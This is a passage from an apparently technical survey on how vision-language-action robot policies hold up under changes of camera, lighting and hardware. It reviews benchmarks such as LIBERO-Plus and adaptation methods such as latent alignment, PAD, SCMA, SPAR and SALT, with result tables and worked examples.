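The same division between appearance and camera position appears in much larger robot policies. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. Many developers test these models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks. LIBERO-Plus, which Fei and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the tasks but changes the camera, the robot's initial state, the lighting, the background, the image noise, the layout of objects or the wording of the instruction.

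*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran six released models on these tests. All six succeeded between 96.5% and 98.1% of the time on the original tasks. The table gives their success rates under each non-language change.

| What changes | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 95.4% | 93.7–98.5% |
| Background | 87.8% | 66.6–95.8% |
| Image noise | 82.5% | 67.2–90.2% |
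| Object layout | 80.0% | 74.9–86.5% |
| Robot | 60.4% | 38.4–75.1% |
| Camera | 58.3% | 40.2–72.7% |

The models were largely robust to changes in lighting but not to every change in appearance. One fell to about 67% with new backgrounds and with image noise. Only three of the six evaluations fully met the researchers' standard for a faithful run, but the pattern holds without the other three. Those that met it averaged 95.3% under lighting changes, 61.9% under robot changes and 59.9% under camera changes.

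*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Its policy succeeded on 88.6% of the original LIBERO tasks. The success rate fell by 1.6 points under lighting changes and by 78.8 points, to 9.8%, under camera changes. The policy uses a map of where the target object appears in the image, and it learns which arm movement goes with each place on the map. In this test, the researchers supplied the object's true outline from the simulator, so the policy had the right location in the image but still moved to the wrong place.

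Suppose an overhead camera shows a target 20 pixels to the right of the gripper, and each pixel covers 1 cm. The correct movement is 20 cm to the right. Dimming the lights changes the pixels' brightness but leaves the target 20 pixels to the right. Turning the camera by 90 degrees can make the same target appear 20 pixels above the gripper. A policy that still treats up in the image as forward moves 20 cm forward and ends up about 28 cm from the target.

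Let $X$ be the target's position in the room and $p=P_c(X)$ its position in the image from camera $c$. During training, the policy learns a rule $g$ that maps $p$ to the correct action. A change of appearance changes neither $p$ nor the correct rule. A new camera $c'$ gives $p'=P_{c'}(X)$, and the correct action for $p'$ is no longer $g(p')$. If the features record positions in the image, the action given the features changes with the camera, which violates the condition in the bottom row of the first table.

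Ignoring the change of camera is therefore the wrong aim, because an encoder that discarded everything that differs between views would also discard where objects appear, which the robot needs to know to act. The correct action for a given physical state stays the same when the camera moves, but positions in the image change, so the policy must either use a different rule for each view or convert image positions into positions relative to the robot. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest the second option, using depth and the camera's calibration to place their map in the robot's coordinates.

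Real deployments can also combine several changes, and testing one change at a time predicts the result poorly. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested six policies on the same 400 task configurations, applying six changes separately and then together. In the worst case, 34.5% of outcomes under the combined changes differed from what the separate tests predicted, which was success if the policy had succeeded under every change alone and failure otherwise. Some configurations failed only under the combination, while others succeeded under it although one change alone had caused failure. These opposite errors can cancel out in an average success rate.

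Shifts that reduce success equally can also cause failures at different stages of a task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, ran one policy on four long household tasks. A moderate camera rotation and a mild blur each reduced success by 18.8 percentage points. Of the failures that appeared under the rotation, 19.0% came at the first stage of the task, compared with 36.4% under the blur. These percentages are based on few failures, since each condition had only 80 episodes, but they suggest that the blur stopped the robot earlier.

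### Training across views

One remedy is to undo the change of view before the image reaches the policy. Batra and Sukhatme add a small network that estimates how far the image has been rotated and turns it back. The method works with an already trained policy, but it covers only a fixed set of rotations within the image plane. Rotating the image cannot correct for a camera that has moved sideways, because the move changes which surfaces are visible.

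Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained policies to produce the same action across camera views, without requiring the same features. They replayed recorded demonstrations in the simulator and rendered each physical state from the usual camera position and a different one. This produced 338,575 pairs of images, with one correct action for each pair.

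Their policy generates an action by starting from random numbers and moving them step by step towards a movement of the arm, following a learned velocity. Let $v_0$ and $v_p$ be the velocities predicted from the two views, and $u$ the correct one. With a penalty strength $\beta$, the loss for a pair is

$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert v_0-u\rVert^2+\lVert v_p-u\rVert^2\big)+\beta\lVert v_p-v_0\rVert^2.$$

The first part already penalises disagreement between the views. If the correct velocity is 1 and the views give 1.2 and 0.6, this part equals 0.10, of which 0.01 comes from the error in their average and 0.09 from the difference between them. In Huang, Wei and colleagues' implementation, the extra penalty makes the total penalty on disagreement about 2.8 times as large.

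They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$, a widely used robot policy from Physical Intelligence, and tested it on the camera changes in LIBERO-Plus. They hid the wrist camera's view from the policy because that view does not change when the main camera moves. Their scores are therefore not comparable with those of models that use both cameras.

| Training | Original camera | Moved cameras |
|---|---|---|
| One camera position | 91.1% | 16.8% |
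| Many positions, without pairs | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Paired views, no extra penalty | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Paired views with the penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Penalty applied to mismatched pairs | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Most of the improvement came from training on many views paired with the correct action, and the penalty added 7.4 points. The last row shows that the penalty does not work as general smoothing. When it compares images of different physical states, it pushes the policy towards one action for all of them. Penalties on the features instead of the actions gave no reliable gain.

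The training and test cameras came from the same families of positions, so the main result is largely interpolation between camera settings. When the researchers trained on only part of the range, the penalty still helped at positions outside it. On a real robot with a camera position absent from training, the success rate on three tasks rose from 53.3% to 74.4%.

### Faults that leave the image unchanged

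Some changes affect the correct command without altering the camera image. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks fixed and changed only the robot's hardware and setup, in eleven ways at five levels of severity. The average success rate across eight models fell from 93.2% with the normal setup to 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest.

OFT-Plus has the same architecture as OpenVLA-OFT but received further training on the changes in LIBERO-Plus. The table compares the two models' success, averaged over severity levels.

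| Fault | Changes the image? | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera turned | Yes | 70.1% | 86.7% |
| Scene camera moved | Yes | 59.0% | 78.7% |
| Different camera lens | Yes | 87.4% | 92.2% |
| Robot base moved | Yes | 58.9% | 60.8% |
| Commands executed in a rotated direction | No | 67.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands too strong or too weak | No | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Control loop at the wrong rate | No | 66.1% | 65.3% |

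The extra visual training helped with all three changes to the scene camera, but not with faults that leave the image unchanged. It also barely helped when the robot's base moved, although that change is visible to the camera. The training therefore helped with changes similar to those it had included, but not with every visible change.

A policy cannot correct for rotated commands in advance using images alone. If poor calibration rotates every movement by 25 degrees, a command to move 10 cm leaves the gripper about 4.3 cm from its goal. The image before the movement is the same with or without the fault, so a policy that sees only that image must give the same command in both cases.

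Changing the form of the command can help where augmentation does not. X-VLA, another model in the comparison, outputs the position the hand should reach instead of the next small movement. It succeeded in 96.8% of episodes with rotated commands, compared with 97.6% normally. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed goal lets the controller keep correcting the remaining error, while errors in small movements can add up. But X-VLA was among the weakest models when the scene camera moved, at 29.5%. A policy that outputs small movements can detect rotated commands only after the arm has moved to the wrong place.

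## Inferring invariance after deployment by aligning features

A robot in a new room can collect camera images there even if nobody supplies rewards or describes what has changed. *Invariance through Inference* (Yoneda, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses such images to adapt a trained policy. Yoneda and colleagues presented the method at a robotics conference in June 2022 under the name latent alignment. The method splits the policy into the encoder $F$, which computes features $z_t=F(o_t)$, and a policy head, which turns those features into an action. Only the encoder changes after deployment. If it learns to give each state the same features that state had in training, the unchanged head will choose the right action.

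### Latent alignment step by step

1. In the training domain, take random actions. Store the features at each step together with the action and the features that followed.
2. Train two small networks on this record. The forward model $C_{\text{fwd}}$ predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The inverse model $C_{\text{inv}}$ predicts the action from two successive sets of features. Freeze both.
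3. In the new domain, take random actions again, and store the images and actions.
4. Train a discriminator $D$ to give high scores to the stored training features and low scores to the features of new images.
5. Update the encoder so that the new features score as high as the old ones and the frozen models predict them correctly. Alternate between steps 4 and 5.

The procedure needs no rewards from the new domain and no pairs of images that show the same state in both domains. The discriminator and the encoder compete over the loss

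$$J_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[D(z_t)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\big[1-D(F(o_t))\big],$$

which the discriminator tries to raise and the encoder tries to lower. It equals 1 plus the difference between the two average scores. If the stored features average 0.8 and the new ones 0.3, the loss is 1.5, and it falls to 1 when the averages are equal. When the discriminator's score can vary only gradually, the largest difference it can achieve measures how far one set of features would have to move to become the other. DANN also trains an encoder against a discriminator, but it does so during training, whereas here the training features stay fixed and only the new ones move.

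The second loss measures how well the frozen models fit the new domain, with $z_t=F(o_t)$ for the new images:

$$J_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\Big[\big\lVert C_{\text{fwd}}(z_t,a_t)-z_{t+1}\big\rVert^2+\big\lVert C_{\text{inv}}(z_t,z_{t+1})-a_t\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

The encoder minimises the sum of the two losses.

Latent alignment aims for features with the same distribution in both domains. For classifiers, this condition fails when label rates differ between domains. Random actions guard against the equivalent problem here. If episodes start in the same way and the laws of motion are the same, a random policy visits each state as often in one domain as in the other, however different the two look. A skilled policy would not, because it would act wrongly on the new images and end up in different states. In his thesis, *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in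 Robotics*, Yoneda (2024) calls random actions "unexpectedly effective" and adds that the method could also be applied to policies that learned by imitating demonstrations.

### How matching can pair the wrong states

Two sets of features can have the same distribution even if the encoder gives one state the features of another. Suppose the training encoder records a cart's position on a track as a number from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right end, and the cart spends equal time at mirrored positions. In the new domain, an encoder that reversed the sign would produce the same distribution. The discriminator could not detect the error, and the policy would push the cart the wrong way.

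The frozen models can detect a reversed sign. In training, a push to the right (action 1) raises the feature by 0.1. With the sign reversed, the same push lowers it by 0.1, so the forward prediction is off by 0.2, which gives a squared error of 0.04. The inverse model infers a push to the left (action −1), which gives a squared error of 4.

However, this check can miss some errors. Suppose an arm must touch a disc that is equally likely to be on the left or right of a table. An encoder that recorded the arm correctly but swapped the two disc positions would satisfy both losses, because the disc stays where it is whatever the arm does. The arm would reach for the wrong side, and only a reward or other information about the goal could reveal the mistake.

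*Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) counts the pairings of clean and altered images that distribution matching cannot distinguish. It assumes that each clean image corresponds to exactly one altered image. If four images occur with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, only one pairing reproduces these frequencies. If all four are equally common, all $4!=24$ pairings do, and 23 of them contain mistakes. In general, if the images form groups of sizes $K_1,K_2,\dots$, with equally common images grouped together, there are $\prod_j K_j!$ such pairings. Rewards can reduce this number, because equally common images may have different rewards.

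### The experiments of 2022

Yoneda and colleagues trained policies on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, then tested them in the Distracting Control Suite, which changes the background, colours or camera position. They used five random seeds. They trained the policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm; DrQ-v2, which trains on slightly shifted images; and SVEA, which trains on strongly altered ones. The table gives the mean return over the nine tasks, with backgrounds at full intensity.

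| Policy | Clean scenes | New background, zero-shot | New background, after alignment | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 498 | 214 | 311 | 34% |
| DrQ-v2 | 961 | 226 | 595 | 50% |
| SVEA | 852 | 450 | 732 | 70% |

Alignment raised the return in 26 of the 27 combinations of task and policy. Individual results varied greatly between seeds. On one finger-turning task, for example, SVEA's return rose from 278 to 491, with standard deviations of 180 and 343. SVEA's mean gain of 282 is more reliable, with a standard error of about 50 if the runs are independent.

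For DrQ-v2, Yoneda and colleagues also compared the three types of distraction and removed each loss in turn. The results for background distractions differ slightly from those above because they come from a separate evaluation.

| What changes | Zero-shot | Full method | Without the dynamics loss | Without the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 228 | 602 | 615 | 176 |
| Colours | 234 | 536 | 534 | 117 |
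| Camera position | 345 | 417 | 407 | 208 |

Alignment recovered about half of the return lost to new backgrounds and 42% of the return lost to new colours, but only 12% of the return lost to a moved camera. On one task, swinging up a pole, alignment lowered the return under a moved camera from 286 to 234. Camera changes are probably harder to learn from random movements because the encoder has to relearn where everything appears in the image, whereas recolouring leaves every object in place. Latent alignment still suits camera changes in principle, since the encoder can learn a new relation between image positions and physical positions while the policy head stays the same.

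The discriminator produced almost all of the gain. With the dynamics loss alone, the policies did worse than with no adaptation. Yoneda and colleagues suggest that this loss can refine features that are already close to the training ones but may push distant features in the wrong direction. They also suggest that removing the loss made little difference because, when a new background only shifts and stretches the features, matching the distributions can undo the change without mixing up states. The encoder also starts from its trained weights, which may keep it away from reversed or scrambled solutions. The experiments therefore give little evidence that the frozen models prevent wrong pairings in practice, though the models might matter for larger changes.

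The 2022 version added a test on a real robot. Yoneda and colleagues trained an SVEA policy to move a simulated Fetch arm to a red disc on a table, then used it to control a real UR5, an arm of a different make. The policy saw only the image from a camera in front of the table. Without adaptation, it repeated one movement towards the edge of the table wherever the disc was, and it succeeded in 3 of 20 episodes (15%). After alignment on random movements of the real arm, it succeeded in about 18 of 20 (90%). Chance is unlikely to explain a rise this large, even with so few episodes. The task was otherwise easy, since the arm moved in two dimensions and an episode counted as a success if the gripper's tip overlapped the disc in the camera image.

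### Comparison with widening the training data

The tests favoured adaptation over augmentation in two ways, so these results do not show that adapting afterwards is better in general. The Distracting Control Suite normally draws a new background, colour scheme or camera position for every episode. Yoneda and colleagues instead drew one at the start and kept it, and they applied only one type of distraction at a time. The encoder therefore had to adjust to only a single background, whereas SVEA's training was meant to cover any background. This setup is a reasonable model of a robot installed in one factory, but not of one that moves between buildings.

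Alignment also used images from the new domain, which the augmented policies did not have. A closer comparison would have given both methods the same images, for instance by blending the new backgrounds into SVEA's training data. This might have narrowed the gap, since mixing in unlabelled images from the new hospital helped in the tumour experiments with targeted augmentation.

The data include one comparison of the two approaches, between DrQ-v2 with alignment and SVEA without it. DrQ-v2 had a higher mean return, 595 compared with 450, but SVEA was better on five of the nine tasks. DrQ-v2's higher mean came mostly from large leads on three tasks, including a reaching task where it scored 685 and SVEA scored 75. DrQ-v2 was also the better policy in clean scenes, so the difference does not come from alignment alone.

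Combining the two methods, by aligning a policy trained with SVEA, gave the highest mean return. Augmentation reduces the initial drop in performance when the background changes, and alignment can reverse part of the drop that remains. Augmentation makes the original training longer and less stable but is only done once, whereas alignment requires new data and further training in every new domain.

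### Other signals for adaptation

*Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) introduced an earlier method, policy adaptation during deployment (PAD), which adjusts the encoder while the policy performs its task. The encoder feeds two heads. One chooses actions and learns from rewards, and the other learns to predict each action from the images before and after it. Rewards are missing after deployment, but the images and actions are still available, so PAD takes one training step on the prediction task after each action. For navigation, the second head instead predicts whether an image has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

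PAD predicts actions rather than the next features because an encoder could predict the next features perfectly by mapping every image to zero, which would be useless. With random colours on nine Control Suite tasks, PAD raised the mean return from 489 to 532. Domain randomisation with 100 training colours averaged 464, and PAD beat it on six of the nine tasks. Its training colours came from the same distribution as the test colours but varied less, because training on the full range failed to converge. Widening the training data can therefore be hard even when the changes at deployment are foreseen.

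PAD helped more when it had longer to adapt. On a walking task, its gain over the unadapted policy was 15% in episodes of normal length and 44% in episodes ten times as long. Hansen and colleagues also used PAD to transfer policies from simulation to a real robot arm, including under continuously changing disco lights.

Yoneda and colleagues compared the two methods using SAC policies trained with PAD's prediction task. These policies had a mean return of 835 in clean scenes.

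| What changes | Zero-shot | PAD | Latent alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 213 | 279 | 425 |
| Colours | 230 | 271 | 402 |
| Camera position | 319 | 326 | 412 |

They suspect that PAD's prediction task does not push the new features towards the distribution on which the policy head was trained. An encoder can keep all the information needed to predict actions but record it in a form the head cannot use. However, latent alignment needs a separate phase of random exploration, whereas PAD can begin adapting during its first episode in the new domain.

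Classifiers can use the confidence of their own predictions instead. Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2020, updates a network on unlabelled test images to reduce the entropy of its predicted class probabilities,

$$-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

Tent updates a model on new images by minimising the entropy of its predictions, which makes them more confident. For example, probabilities of 60% and 40% have an entropy of 0.67, while probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.33. If the answer with 60% probability is wrong, the update makes the model more confident in its mistake. Tent adjusts only a scale and an offset for each channel. It normalises the channels with means and standard deviations from the new images, and this alone removes part of a change in style.

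This approach is not easy to apply to robots. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* that such objectives do not directly supply targets for a sequence of continuous movements. For example, a policy that outputs "move 3.2 cm" may have no class probabilities to sharpen.

### When alignment should fail

Latent alignment assumes that the two domains share the same states, rewards and dynamics, and that the image contains all the information the policy needs. The 2022 experiments largely met these conditions, so the failures described below are inferred from the assumptions, not observed in tests.

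The first condition is that both records contain the same states in the same proportions. Suppose the cart was on the left half of the track 50% of the time in training, but is there 80% of the time in the new domain because episodes there start further left. As with unequal tumour rates, exact matching then gives at least 30% of the new images the features of the wrong side.

Changed dynamics can make both losses lower for a wrong encoder than for a correct one. If worn motors move an arm half as far per command, random actions spread its positions over half the distance. An encoder that doubled every distance would match the training distribution. It would also fit the frozen models, since each command would appear to have its usual effect. But the policy would then treat a gripper 5 cm from the centre as if it were 10 cm away.

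Random actions that are harmless for a simulated cart would be dangerous for a car in traffic. Yoneda and colleagues note that another exploration strategy can replace them. The replacement would have to be safe and visit similar states in both domains, which rules out running the trained policy while it responds wrongly to its surroundings. Random actions also seldom reach the later stages of a long task. For example, an arm that moves at random will rarely pick up a cup, so neither record will contain much about held cups. Yoneda and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tasks were simple and easy to reverse, and leave longer, multi-stage tasks to future work.

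Finally, alignment to one fixed appearance goes out of date. An encoder that a robot aligned in the morning may be wrong by dusk, and the light changes again while the robot collects a new record. PAD's continuous updates suit changing light better, though its gains in the 2022 tests were small.

### Translating the image instead of the features

Zhou and colleagues' method, self-consistent model-based adaptation (SCMA), leaves the whole policy unchanged, including its encoder. It trains a separate network to turn each distracting image into a clean one, which the policy then receives as usual. To learn what clean images should look like, SCMA first trains a world model, a network that predicts future images and rewards, in the training domain. Three losses then guide the translation:

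- The frozen world model should find the translated images consistent with its own predictions.
- A further network should be able to rebuild the distracting image from the translated one. Otherwise, the translator could ignore its input and output an unrelated clean scene.
- The world model should predict the right rewards from the translated images.

Unlike latent alignment and PAD, the third loss requires rewards from the new domain. The table gives mean returns on five Control Suite tasks, with and without that loss.

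| What changes | SCMA with rewards | SCMA without rewards | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video background | 841 | 317 | 159 |
| Moving camera | 861 | 451 | 703 |
| Colours | 906 | 646 | 652 |
| A quarter of each image covered | 895 | 312 | 140 |

Rewards account for much of SCMA's success. Without them, its average over the four conditions is 432, slightly above PAD's 413, and it does much worse than PAD when the camera moves. On video backgrounds, SCMA without rewards averaged 317, while SVEA averaged 468 on the same tasks with no adaptation. Augmentation therefore beat reward-free adaptation, the reverse of what the averages for DrQ-v2 and SVEA suggested in the 2022 tests. Zhou and colleagues did not test latent alignment, so the two sets of results are not enough to rank the methods.

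Rewards helped, for example, when the policy had to catch a ball in a cup against a video background, where the return was 809 with rewards and 215 without. The ball covers so few pixels that a translated image can look almost perfect without it, but the policy cannot do the task if the ball is missing. Rewards make the translator preserve such small details and also help rule out wrong pairings.

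Different policies can share a translator, which gives it a practical advantage over a new encoder. Zhou and colleagues trained a translator with a Dreamer policy, which learns its behaviour from a world model's predictions, then placed it in front of a policy trained with SGQN, an augmentation method. With a quarter of each image covered, SGQN's mean return rose from 276 to 519. A translator trained on a standing task also worked for walking, with a return of 652 compared with 722 for one trained on walking.

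The evidence from real robots is weaker. The researchers measured how accurately a network could infer a robot's movements from recorded images of it grasping an apple. Translation reduced the squared error from 3.75 to 3.52 with fruit in the background, from 3.83 to 3.73 under blue light, and from 3.22 to 3.10 under varying light. The error in the normal scene was 2.86. The test did not involve controlling the robot.

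### Aligning images with a fixed plan space

*Stable Planning through Aligned Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Soltani and Agostinelli, 2026) also keeps a world model fixed, but trains the alignment before deployment. Its method, SPAR, plans long sequences of moves in puzzles such as the Rubik's Cube. The world model represents each clean image as a list of zeros and ones and predicts how a move changes the list. SPAR trains an alignment network to output the original image's list when given a copy altered with new backgrounds, lighting, blur or other effects.

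This avoids wrong pairings, because every altered image comes with its clean original. However, someone must anticipate the changes. SPAR therefore aligns features, as Yoneda and colleagues do, but relies on widened training data.

Rounding makes the alignment exact when the errors are small. If the right list is 1, 0, 1 and the network outputs 0.8, 0.3, 0.6, rounding recovers it. If the last output were 0.4 instead, it would round to 0 and give the planner the wrong position. The planner also needs exact matches to recognise positions it has already considered. With rounding, the world model stayed accurate over 10,000 moves on the cube, while a version without rounding became inaccurate.

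SPAR solved 89.9% of cubes across 16 kinds of visual change and 96.3% of puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban across 18. Without the alignment network, the same planner solved none of the altered puzzles. The alignment network had trained on the same kinds of change, so these results test SPAR on new puzzles but not on new kinds of appearance. SPAR also solved 5 of 10 real cubes from phone photographs, which do test a new kind of appearance because its training data contained no photographs of a cube.

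Soltani and Agostinelli also widened the world model's training data by training it directly on the altered images. With the same architecture, it predicted the next list with about 50% accuracy, while the alignment network reached about 90% on altered images it had not seen. Direct training is difficult partly because two images of the same cube can produce different lists, and random changes between successive images make a predictable move look unpredictable. In this setting, keeping the clean model fixed and aligning new images to it worked better than training the model on everything, even though both methods had access to the same altered images.

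### Adapting large robot policies

Vision-language-action models offer another way to pair images with the right targets. Many of them plan a chunk of movements, carry out the first part, and plan again from a new image. In a method called SALT, Lee and colleagues use the leftover, which is the part of the previous chunk that the model didn't carry out. Suppose a model plans six movements and carries out three. If fog then obscures the camera, the model's next plan may be poor, but the three leftover movements were planned from a clear image and apply to the same moments as the first three of the new plan.

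When SALT detects a sudden change in the model's visual features, it updates a small set of parameters to move the new plan towards the leftover, then plans again. The leftover of the improved plan becomes the next target, so the correction can continue after the original plan has run out. Across 1,000 cases with one of the models, the median distance from the plan that a clear image would have produced was 0.64 for the leftover and 1.29 for the disrupted plan.

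The table gives average success on ten LIBERO tasks under five disruptions: motion blur, Gaussian blur, zoom blur, glass blur and fog. ActMAD matches statistics of the network's internal activations, so it is the method in the comparison most similar to latent alignment. BID doesn't update the model. It generates several plans and chooses one that agrees with the unexecuted part of the previous plan.

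| Method | SmolVLA | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.9% | 58.7% |
| ActMAD | 44.5% | 60.4% |
| BID | 46.0% | 63.1% |
| Training on the model's own current plan | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| SALT | 53.2% | 66.0% |

SALT gained 9.3 and 7.3 points, while matching statistics with ActMAD gained 0.6 and 1.7. With 1,000 episodes for each average, the ActMAD gains could be chance. A target for the right moment evidently helped more here than matching overall distributions. But ActMAD is not the method of Yoneda and colleagues, and it had no random exploration in the new conditions, so the result does not show how well full latent alignment would work on such models. On GR00T N1.7, BID achieved more than half of SALT's gain without training, which suggests that consistency with the earlier plan explains much of the benefit.

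When Lee and colleagues trained SmolVLA towards the plan it would have made from a clear image, which is unavailable in practice, success reached 56.9%. SALT came within 4 percentage points of the success rate with this ideal target. On a real robot, SALT raised average task progress from 0.49 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, under disruptions that included switching off the lights and covering a camera. The approach depends on a clear view at the start, because if the fog is there from the first image, every leftover comes from a foggy image too.

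Models that predict future images have a different source of targets, the images that the camera later records. *Test-Time Training for Visual Foresight Vision-Language-Action Models* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) updates such a model using the difference between the predicted and recorded images, without rewards or a record of clean features. Unfamiliar surroundings can damage both the predicted image and the action based on it, but indiscriminate updates also cause problems, so the method filters the updates. The paper reports that this method makes the models less vulnerable to new conditions with modest extra computation.
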